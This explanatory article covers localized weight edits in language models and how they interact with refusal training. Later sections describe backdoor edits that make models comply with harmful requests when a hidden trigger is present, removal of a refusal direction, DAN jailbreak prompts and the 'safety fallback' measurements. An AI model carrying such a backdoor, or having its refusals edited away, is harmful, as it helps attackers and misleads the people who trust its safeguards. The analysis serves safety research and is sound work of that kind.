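# Localized weight edits and refusal behavior in safety-trained language models

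## How chat models learn to refuse, and what it means to edit their weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, get further training to answer requests and safety training to decline harmful ones. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and change it. A localized edit is a small change to a few weight matrices, meant to alter the model's response to one kind of input and leave its other responses alone. Researchers first used such edits to change single facts. Some have since tried to change refusals this way, with uneven results that are evidence about how a model stores its safety training.

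### One token at a time

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From this sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

Each new token depends on the prompt and the answer so far, and no step commits the model to a finished answer. If the answer opens with "Sure", that word becomes part of the input for the next step. The model still computes new probabilities at the twentieth token, where "sorry" or "but" can be the most likely choice even though the opening words indicated compliance.

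Within one step, the computation passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which is a few thousand entries long in models with seven or eight billion weights. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then computes two more vectors and adds them on. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the rule in this form:

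vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers added. The running sum is called the residual stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

Attention carries information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over only that position and the ones before it, then brings in a weighted mix of their contents. This lets a word in the middle of a request affect the computation at the end, where the answer begins.

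The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Researchers link much of a model's recall of facts to the MLPs.

The output matrices of the MLP and attention modules matter most here because their results go directly into the residual stream. The embedding matrices also write to the residual stream. A localized edit typically changes one or a few of these matrices.

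A vector also has a component along any chosen direction. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a component of 3 along the direction (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4). The arithmetic is the same in four thousand dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions, where the component along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or removing it changes what the model does. Barez and colleagues find good support for the hypothesis with some concepts and clear counterexamples with others, and they treat it as a useful approximation.

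### From predicting text to refusing requests

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Few developers publish what goes into the later stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 family is a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

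Three further training stages turn a pretrained model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

Models can learn to refuse at any of these stages, but supervised fine-tuning is the clearest example. The developer mixes ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and polite refusals. Training then raises the probability of each token in the sample answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A small share of refusals can be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that when about 5% of the training examples are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The proportions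 in Olmo 3 are similar. Safety datasets supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million prompts used to fine-tune its smaller reasoning model (4%) and about 11,900 of the 200,000 prompts used for preference training (6%).

Safety data makes up a small part of the Olmo mix, but one safety dataset, WildJailbreak, contains more than 262,000 prompts with responses. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes four kinds of prompt in it: harmful and harmless requests, each worded either directly or adversarially. The harmless requests are there because a model can learn to refuse too much. According to *RISA* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found that a little safety data made their models safer, but too much made the models refuse safe prompts.

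Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured both effects on the same base models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse in three different ways and tested it on 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised. The base model gave a harmful answer to 65.5% of them. That fell to 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% when the training examples also included written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and 1.2% after a form of preference training. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused rose from 6% to between 34% and 60%. The internal direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts moved away from the base model's under every method, and the method with written reasoning moved it somewhere different from the other two. The preference-trained models were trained on a different and smaller set of prompts, so the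 method does not explain all of that contrast, but two models that refuse equally often may still compute the refusal differently.

Models can refuse some harmful queries even before safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates between 15% and 48% for models with pretraining alone. Safety training also usually leaves the knowledge behind a harmful answer in place, so a model that stops refusing may be able to give one. Barez and colleagues cite work that likens safety fine-tuning to a wrapper around abilities the model still has.

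### Four ways to change what a model does

Safety training is one of several ways to change a model's behavior, and these methods differ in what they alter. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares the model to a landscape that each input crosses, where prompting changes the starting point, steering deflects the path, and fine-tuning reshapes the ground.

Prompting changes only the input, for instance by putting "do not give instructions for making weapons" at the top of every conversation. It is easy and often works better than more invasive methods. But the instruction can become less effective over a long conversation, and whoever controls the input can remove it.

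Steering adds a vector to the model's internal states, or removes one, while the model runs. A common method is to run the model on pairs of contrasting inputs, average the difference between their internal states, and add that average to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The weights don't change, so the original behavior returns when the steering stops. A steering vector often works less well on inputs unlike those used to compute it.

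Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, changes many weights a little at a time, and is hard to undo without a copy of the old weights. Ostermann and colleagues add that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models on people's preferences, often changes a model's behavior broadly when the developer wanted a targeted change.

To edit weights directly, the editor works out what a particular matrix should return for a particular input and computes the change that produces it, without needing a long series of examples. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the aim as updating specific factual associations while disturbing the model's behavior on other inputs as little as possible. Keeping that disturbance small is called locality, or specificity.

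Some interventions can be made either by steering or by permanently changing the weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, prove that removing a direction from the residual stream at run time is equivalent to changing the weights of every component that writes to the stream so that none can add anything along that direction. This weight change is not a localized edit in the sense used here, because it applies to every input.

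### An association and a disposition

The standard example of a localized edit comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The model they studied completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". They treated this as a stored association between a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (location) and an object (Seattle). They changed the object to Paris by applying a rank-one update, about the simplest change one can make to a matrix, to a single MLP. They fitted the update to that one fact, adding random lead-in text so that the edit would hold in varied contexts.

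Refusing harmful requests is a disposition, a tendency that appears across many different inputs. It has no single subject or fixed wording, and it appears with both blunt and disguised requests about weapons, fraud or defamation. Safety training is broad because it rewards refusal across many topics and phrasings, while a localized edit is local because the editor fits it to one input or a few. These terms do not by themselves specify how many weights changed or where in the network the behavior is located.

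*EigenBench* (2025) offers a modest test of whether models have dispositions at all. The experiment ran five chat models under five different persona instructions and had the models assess one another. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the resulting scores. The underlying model accounted for the other 21%, so something about the model persisted from one persona to the next.

Most editing research deals with facts, because they give the editor a clear target and make the result easy to test. Its findings may not apply to behavior. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) reports a direct comparison in which Llama-3.1-8B was taught several kinds of new material while only its early, middle or late layers could change. The material included invented facts and behavioral rules that each specified an action and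 a condition for when to apply it.

The two components of the rules, the action and when to hold back, could be separated. Changing only the late layers was enough for the model to learn the action, with 93% accuracy against 94% when every layer could change. But changing the middle layers was much better than changing the late ones at teaching the model when to hold back, by about 22 percentage points, and this advantage recurred in all five models that Ramnauth and Scassellati tried. Changing the late layers alone gave only 52% on the facts, against 90% for the whole network, so the results don't show that facts sit in one place while behavior is spread out. The rules were also synthetic, refusal was not among them, and the method was a light form of fine-tuning, not direct editing. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that an edit in one place could install a new action without changing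 whatever decides when the old one applies.

### The puzzle

*DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined edits meant to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests whenever a hidden trigger is present. Many edited models began by agreeing, then refused partway through the answer, which Jiang and colleagues named safety fallback. If refusal were a list of associations, one for each harmful request, an editor could prevent this by replacing an entry, as Meng and colleagues replaced Seattle.

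Edited models fall back only some of the time. Across four earlier editing methods, three models and three sets of harmful prompts, between 31% and 68% of answers counted as fallbacks. The same methods produced harmful answers in 41% to 75% of cases, compared with 4% to 31% for the unedited models given the same inputs. An answer can contain a phrase that counts as a fallback and still be harmful, so a fallback score of 50% does not mean that half the edits failed. In some rows of the results, the two rates add up to more than 100%.

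Arditi and colleagues found an apparently opposite result in 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, removing a single direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusal across a test set of 100 harmful instructions, while adding it increased refusal. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

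A model edited to give one particular response often goes back to refusing, while removing one direction among thousands suppresses refusal across very different requests. The localized edit changes what a few matrices return for one kind of input. The removal acts on every layer and token position, so it still applies at the twentieth token, where a model with a localized edit may start to refuse. This may explain much of the difference in results, but it does not show that refusal consists of only one direction. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can switch refusal on and off may be only one of several structures in the model that represent refusal.

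## How a localized edit is made and how its locality is measured

The standard editing methods treat an MLP's output matrix W as a map from keys to values. The key k is the long vector that W receives, and the value v = Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To edit a fact, researchers change W so that it maps one key to a different value.

### The matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues proposed the following account of how a model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At "Tower", the last token of the subject, the keys in the middle layers identify the landmark, and the values carry what the model has learned about it, including its location. Attention in later layers copies that information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts "Paris".

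*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) had already described these layers as memories. It treats each entry of the long vector as a separate memory cell. For each cell, the first MLP matrix detects a pattern in the text, and the matching part of the second matrix makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely. Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole second matrix, W, as one memory that stores many key–value pairs, each only approximately, as the best compromise among all of them.

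The same numbers in the matrix help produce the output for every key, so changing them for the Eiffel Tower may also change the output for the Louvre.

### ROME step by step

Meng and colleagues named their method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Suppose an editor wants the model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The editor first computes the key, k*, by running the model on 50 short random passages, each followed by "The Eiffel Tower", and averaging the input to W at the last subject token. The editor takes an average because this input varies slightly with the text before the subject.

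The editor next finds the value, v*, while keeping the weights fixed. This is a vector that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's usual output at that token. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

The last step is to change W so that it maps k* to v* while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible. Nobody has a list of the keys a trained model uses, so Meng and colleagues ran the model on a sample of Wikipedia text and computed the covariance of the keys, C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the old keys. C records how much the keys vary along each direction.

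The new matrix then follows from a short derivation. Assume that W is already the best fit to the old pairs. Changing it by some Δ then adds a total squared error of ‖ΔK‖², which the editor wants to minimize subject to the condition (W + Δ)k* = v*. The standard technique for minimizing under a constraint gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the change, and the condition on k* gives Λ:

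W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired and current outputs of the matrix. The factor C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions common among other keys.

As an example with two weights, let W = (1, 0), C = diag(4, 1), k* = (1, 1) and v* = 3. The current output for k* is 1, so the gap is 2. C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), its dot product with k* is 1.25, and Λ is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The change is 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6), which gives W' = (1.4, 1.6).

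The edit reaches its target, since 1.4 + 1.6 = 3, but it also changes the output for the common key (1, 0) from 1 to 1.4 and the output for the rarer key (0, 1) from 0 to 1.6. Without C, the smallest change would have been (1, 1), which moves both outputs by 1. Using the covariance shifts most of the disturbance onto the rarer key, which lowers the total error but does not protect an input that depends on that key.

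For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ times k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how much k overlaps with k*. The key (4, −1) has zero overlap with k*, so its output is 4 both before and after the edit. The edit is therefore local only to the extent that other keys do not overlap with k*. Subjects that a person would call unrelated can have overlapping keys, and the formula is the same whether v* encodes a city, a moral judgment or the start of a compliant answer.

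### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, and the disturbances accumulate over successive edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a follow-up by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts together.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It first calculates what the residual stream should contain after layer 8, then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the needed change. It then recomputes the model's internal states, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues in this way until layer 8 supplies the rest.

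Within each layer, MEMIT also relaxes ROME's condition on the new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT includes any mismatch in a total squared error that it minimizes. This lets MEMIT fit a large batch of facts in one calculation. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited facts, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

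Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) presented *AlphaEdit* as a small addition to such methods that tries to prevent the disturbance. Let K₀ hold the keys that the editor wants to protect. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the edited matrix gives the same output as before for every protected key. Changes with this property make up the null space of K₀. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix that removes any part of a proposed change outside this space, and fits the new facts with what is left.

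The table below shows how the methods differ on the two-weight example. The MEMIT calculation counts the new pair as one more key alongside those in C. The AlphaEdit calculation protects only the common key and omits a small penalty on the size of the change.

| | Weights | Edited key (1, 1), target 3 | Common key (1, 0) | Rarer key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
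| ROME | (1.4, 1.6) | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (1.22, 0.89) | 2.11 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| AlphaEdit | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

MEMIT disturbs the other keys less but misses the target value, although it can be set to weight new facts more heavily. AlphaEdit leaves the output for the common key unchanged but shifts the output for the rarer key more than ROME does. If the editor protected the rarer key as well, the edit would be impossible because no unprotected direction would remain.

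Real models come close to that last situation. Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and found that hardly any direction is completely unused. They therefore treated a direction as free if the corresponding eigenvalue was below 0.01, which means the protected keys had very little weight along it. The proof assumes a true null space, so in practice the protection is approximate. It also covers only keys like those in the sample.

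### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

Most editing papers report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits that work on the prompt used to make them. Generalization is the share that also work on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, the usual measure of locality, is the share of other prompts on which the model still gives the answer it should.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert, each with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome counts as effective if the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". The neighbors are subjects for which the old answer is true, such as other landmarks in Paris, and for them the model should still favor "Paris". These neighbors make the test fairly demanding, because similar subjects are the most likely to have overlapping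 keys.

A single ROME edit performs well on these measures. On GPT-2 XL it scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalization and 75.4% for specificity, compared with 78.1% specificity for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy, but its specificity fell to 40.4%.

Specificity drops as edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a steady decline on neighboring facts when researchers edited GPT-J one fact at a time, with both ROME and MEMIT. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. MEMIT ended with 65.7% efficacy and 51.6% specificity, and that specificity is close to what guessing between two answers would give. AlphaEdit did far better, with 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% specificity, but its specificity was still more than 21 points below the unedited model's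 89.5%, despite a proof that the method preserves other knowledge. This is probably because a change that reaches the Eiffel Tower's key through the little-used directions also reaches the keys of similar landmarks, which the Wikipedia sample may not have covered.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores on the original models. At 5,000 edits, however, efficacy had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, a recovery they could not explain. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and they suggest that this breaks the assumption that a change in W reaches the stream unaltered. They suspect that the method fails on Phi-3 because the model combines several matrices into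 one.

### What the scores leave out

A specificity score can be hard to interpret even when the experiment is sound. On ZsRE, another common dataset, specificity is the model's accuracy on an unrelated question. Meng and colleagues noted that this score detects damage poorly, since GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before any edit and between 23% and 25% after every method they tried.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* reports that an unedited Llama 3 chat model agreed with the dataset's answer on only 33% of 2,000 ZsRE specificity questions. For the other 67%, the test cannot show whether an edit preserved the model's knowledge, because the model lacked that knowledge before the edit. The model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right on those questions, because the test supplies the earlier words of the answer and the rest is often easy to guess. For example, "Institute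 of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" whatever the question was. The comparison used in CounterFact can miss large changes in a model's predictions, because an edited model passes as long as it rates the old answer as more likely than one particular new one. The paper proposes dropping the reference answers and comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the edit. This fits the definition of locality much better, since locality concerns whether the model's predictions change, not whether they are correct.

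According to *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), the standard tests also check only the next few tokens the model produces after a short prompt. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what these tests miss. In a typical editing test, the researcher feeds the correct answer into the model token by token and checks each prediction, so one wrong token cannot cause later errors. The researcher also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer.

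Yang and colleagues let edited models write answers until they stopped on their own, then had another language model judge the results. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously answered wrongly, average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. Two methods that attach extra memory to the model instead of editing its existing weights lowered the average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. Models edited with these methods often gave the correct answer and then added errors. ROME scored higher, but its success rate still fell from 95.5% on the usual tests to 58.5%.

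An edit meant to change a refusal has to hold for the whole answer, whereas a factual edit mainly has to change a few words, such as the name of a city. A test that checks only the first few words of an answer therefore counts a refusal edit as a success even if the model refuses two sentences later.

Suresh and Hariharan had a similar problem with AlphaEdit. Their edited models produced incoherent text even though they matched the published scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity. Fixing a bug in the text-generation code improved the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the software or the edits.

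The three scores also do not measure whether related facts have changed to match the edit, such as the country the tower is now in. Yang and colleagues list a fourth common measure, portability, which tests whether the model can reason with the edited fact. Standard tests rarely include questions about the edited fact for which the new answer would be wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes tests with negated statements and fact-checking questions, in which even leading methods often relied on shortcuts. A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" with "Rome" has linked the two names without learning that the tower is in Rome.

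Testing neighboring facts also reveals little about a model's refusals. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 chat model. When all the edits concerned ordinary facts, the model gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of malicious questions and had a specificity of 82.0%. When half of the edits instead taught it to agree with malicious prompts, unsafe answers rose to 55.4%, but specificity also rose, to 86.3%, so the result looked slightly better on the standard scores.

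### Where an edit works and where a fact is

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran the model on a factual prompt and saved its internal states, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that it usually failed to give the correct answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved state and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. If restoring a state recovers the answer, that state carries information about the fact.

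In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, and further tests pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers. ROME edits also generalized best when made in the middle layers at that token. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

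That match held for averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact, tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each one at several layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally change, yet editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

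Part of this may be because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to produce it from a noisy prompt. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. The experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the result may not extend to larger models or to behavior.

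Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing that the last subject token matters, and editing there does work better than editing at other tokens. They explain the mismatch by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. The original association may still be in the weights after the edit, with its effect on the answer outweighed.

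In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, an article from the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same gap for truthfulness, a behavior closer to a disposition. They measured it in Alpaca-7B on 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. Earlier researchers had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each of the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones.

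Wang and Veitch first repeated that experiment with 16 sets of randomly chosen heads. The selected heads did much better, and random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. Then they replaced the fixed vectors with the best change they could find by training, still confined to the chosen heads. With this stronger intervention, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training the attention output matrices in every layer. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough alone, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

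The original contrast between selected and random heads was therefore largely due to the weakness of the first intervention. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be specially connected to how the model ranks given answers. This evidence comes from one model and one behavior. The changes were also not localized edits in the sense of ROME, because they were confined to a small part of the network but not to one kind of input. The objection still applies to such edits, because if five separate heads can each produce the behavior, success at any one of them cannot show that the behavior is stored there.

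A successful edit shows that changing the weights at that location is enough to alter the measured output. It does not show that the old behavior was stored in those weights, or that the edit removed it. In a model trained to refuse, the standard tests would miss a case in which the edited matrix produces an agreeable opening while the weights that originally led the model to refuse remain unchanged and still contribute to every later token.

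## Edited models that start to comply and then refuse

Jiang and colleagues came across safety fallback, in which an edited model starts to answer and then refuses, while studying backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that takes effect only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can add one to an open-weight model and upload the altered copy as if it were the original. The copy will still refuse harmful requests that don't contain the trigger.

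Backdoor edits work like factual edits. The trigger supplies the key, as the Eiffel Tower did in the factual example, and the editor looks for a value that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure". When one Llama 2 model edited this way with ROME was asked for a poem encouraging people to join extremist groups, its first sentence introduced the poem and its second declined to write it.

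### Three models and four editing methods

In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues edited the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with each of four earlier methods: ROME, MEMIT, and the backdoor methods BadEdit and JailbreakEdit.

The tests of the edited models used three sets of harmful prompts. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") set contains prompts meant to talk a model out of its restrictions, often through role-play. Do-Not-Answer consists mostly of short questions that a safe model should decline. The Misuse set contains requests for help with dangerous or illegal acts. Its compilers took many of its prompts from Do-Not-Answer and had GPT-4 write longer versions of the short ones, so these two sets are not independent tests.

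A classifier sorts answers into six types: refusing, disputing the request, giving a balanced discussion, warning of harm or recommending a professional, declining for lack of ability, and following the instruction directly. The attack success rate is the share of answers of the last type. The safety fallback rate is the share of answers that begin with an affirmative phrase and later include a contrastive expression, such as "but", or a refusal, such as "I cannot".

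The table gives both rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the trigger present.

| | DAN: success | DAN: fallback | Do-Not-Answer: success | Do-Not-Answer: fallback | Misuse: success | Misuse: fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.9 | 75.2 | 7.7 | 93.7 | 22.3 | 82.5 |
| BadEdit | 65.2 | 38.1 | 63.5 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 64.3 |
| ROME | 70.9 | 41.7 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 46.4 | 68.0 |
| MEMIT | 74.3 | 51.4 | 62.8 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
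| JailbreakEdit | 75.4 | 48.3 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 67.4 |

MEMIT edits, for example, succeeded on 61% to 74% of the prompts and had fallback rates of 51% to 64%. Model size does not seem to matter much. In further tests on Llama models with 3 and 13 billion weights, the four methods had fallback rates between 23% and 66%.

Without the trigger, the edited versions of the three main models complied with between 4% and 24% of the harmful prompts, and the unedited models complied with between 5% and 34%. The edits therefore had the local effect an attacker wants, leaving ordinary refusals in place. This design means that whatever produces those refusals is still in the model when the trigger appears.

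Jiang and colleagues also tracked how likely the models were to produce a refusal word at each position in the answer. With the earlier methods, that probability often rose between about the 10th and the 27th token, after the agreeable opening. The sample answers in the paper fit this range. Six of them agree for a full clause and then refuse after 10 to 16 words. By then the model has usually finished restating the request and would have to start on the content.

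An edit that also targeted refusal reduced fallback, but left it at 18% to 54% across the three models.

### What counts as a fallback

Oddly, the unedited model has the highest fallback rate in every column of the table, though nobody had edited it to open with agreement. Across all three models, the unedited versions' rates ranged from 75% to 96%.

These figures can hardly describe answers that begin by complying. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the same three models, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The prompts were different, but a model that nearly always starts by refusing on one harmful set is unlikely to start by complying on 85% to 96% of another.

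Answers that comply and then refuse are rare in unedited models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied seven such models, including the same versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their detector recognized refusals by their opening words, so it would miss any refusal that started with agreement. It missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of refusals, depending on the model, but only 4.3% of the misses complied first and then refused, so these answers made up less than 1% of all refusals.

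The unedited models' fallbacks must therefore be almost all plain refusals. For the three unedited models, the success and fallback rates on each set of prompts also add up to between 97% and 106%, which is roughly what we would expect if every answer that did not comply counted as a fallback.

A keyword search could produce this result. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". A search for refusal words like "sorry" or contrastive words like "but" would count these as fallbacks unless it also checked that the answer began with agreement. It is unclear whether this happened, because Jiang and colleagues name the classifier behind their success rate but don't say how they labeled fallbacks.

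The definition also varies. In the main text, a contrastive expression or a refusal is enough to count, while the appendix describes contrastive conjunctions *and* refusal expressions. An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Safety Fallback in Editing-based Backdoor Injection on LLMs* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), listed "but" as a contrastive expression, separate from explicit refusals such as "sorry", whereas the later version lists it as a refusal word. This matters because a model can write "but this is illegal" and then answer the question anyway.

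The sample answers show how much variety the label has to cover. They come from Llama 2 and include 12 produced by the four earlier methods with the trigger present, one for each method on each of three questions:

- Two comply outright.
- Two announce the extremist poem and then refuse to write it.
- Two begin "Sure, I cannot", so the agreement lasts one word.
- One is a plain refusal from the first word.
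- Three offer help and then give only warnings, without ever saying no.
- One says that there are several ways to drive while drunk, advises against it, and goes on to give tips for driving sober.
- One avoids the request for a poem by remarking that there are no known cases of such use.

The researchers chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often edited models start to comply and then refuse. They do confirm that genuine reversals happen, and that a search for "but", "however" and "cannot" would also pick up several other kinds of answer.

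### How many answers really turned back

An answer that starts to comply and then refuses (a fallback) should not count as a success, because the classifier has a separate category for refusals. If both labels worked as intended, few answers would be both successes and fallbacks, and the two rates would add up to about 100% or less. Their sum exceeds 100% in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, earlier method and prompt set.

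On the DAN prompts, the MEMIT edit of Llama-3.1-8B had a success rate of 74.3% and a fallback rate of 51.4%. These add up to 125.7%, so at least 25.7% of the answers must have been counted as both. Some of these may be harmful answers with a disclaimer attached, in which case the edit worked and the "fallback" did not hinder the attacker. Others may be refusals that the classifier scored as compliance because they opened agreeably. The published rates are not enough to tell these cases apart.

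The success rate S and the fallback rate F limit the share of answers that both fell back and failed to comply. That share can be no larger than F or 100 − S (the share of all answers that failed), whichever is smaller. It can be no smaller than F − S, or zero if that is negative. For the MEMIT edit on DAN prompts, the share is between 0% and 25.7%, so at most half of the answers counted in the headline fallback rate of 51.4% were failed attacks.

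The lower limit is zero in 28 of the 36 combinations, though not exactly the same 28. It is highest for BadEdit on Qwen2.5 with the Do-Not-Answer prompts, where the fallback rate was 68.2% and the success rate was 45.6%, so at least 22.6% of answers both counted as fallbacks and failed to comply. Some of these may be plain refusals, in which the edit had no effect.

On the DAN prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, BadEdit had the lowest success rate and the lowest fallback rate, while MEMIT and JailbreakEdit had the highest of both. If fallback mainly measured failed attacks, methods that succeed more often should fall back less, as they mostly did on the Misuse prompts.

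Adding the trigger to DAN prompts cut the measured success rate of the unedited Qwen2.5 from 31.0% to 11.5%, even though that model had no backdoor to activate. In the same test, the rates for the two unedited Llama models changed by less than three percentage points. Small differences in success rate are therefore weak evidence that one editing method works better than another, at least for Qwen2.5.

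The experiment does show that every earlier method raised compliance far above the unedited model's level but left about a quarter or more of the prompts without a direct answer. The rise in refusal words between the 10th and 27th tokens is better evidence of a return to refusal mid-answer than the fallback rate is, because it shows where in the answer those words become likely and does not depend on labeling whole answers. Both measures, however, count "but", which is common in harmless prose. How often an edited model starts to comply and then refuses remains unknown.

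### Two readings of the return

On the broad-refusal reading of fallback, many parts of the model respond to the harmful request and continue to favor refusal at every token. The edit changes what one or a few matrices return at the trigger, which is enough to produce the first few words of compliance, but the rest of the model then outweighs it. If this reading is right, fallback is evidence that safety training is stored widely enough in the model to survive a local change and restore the refusal.

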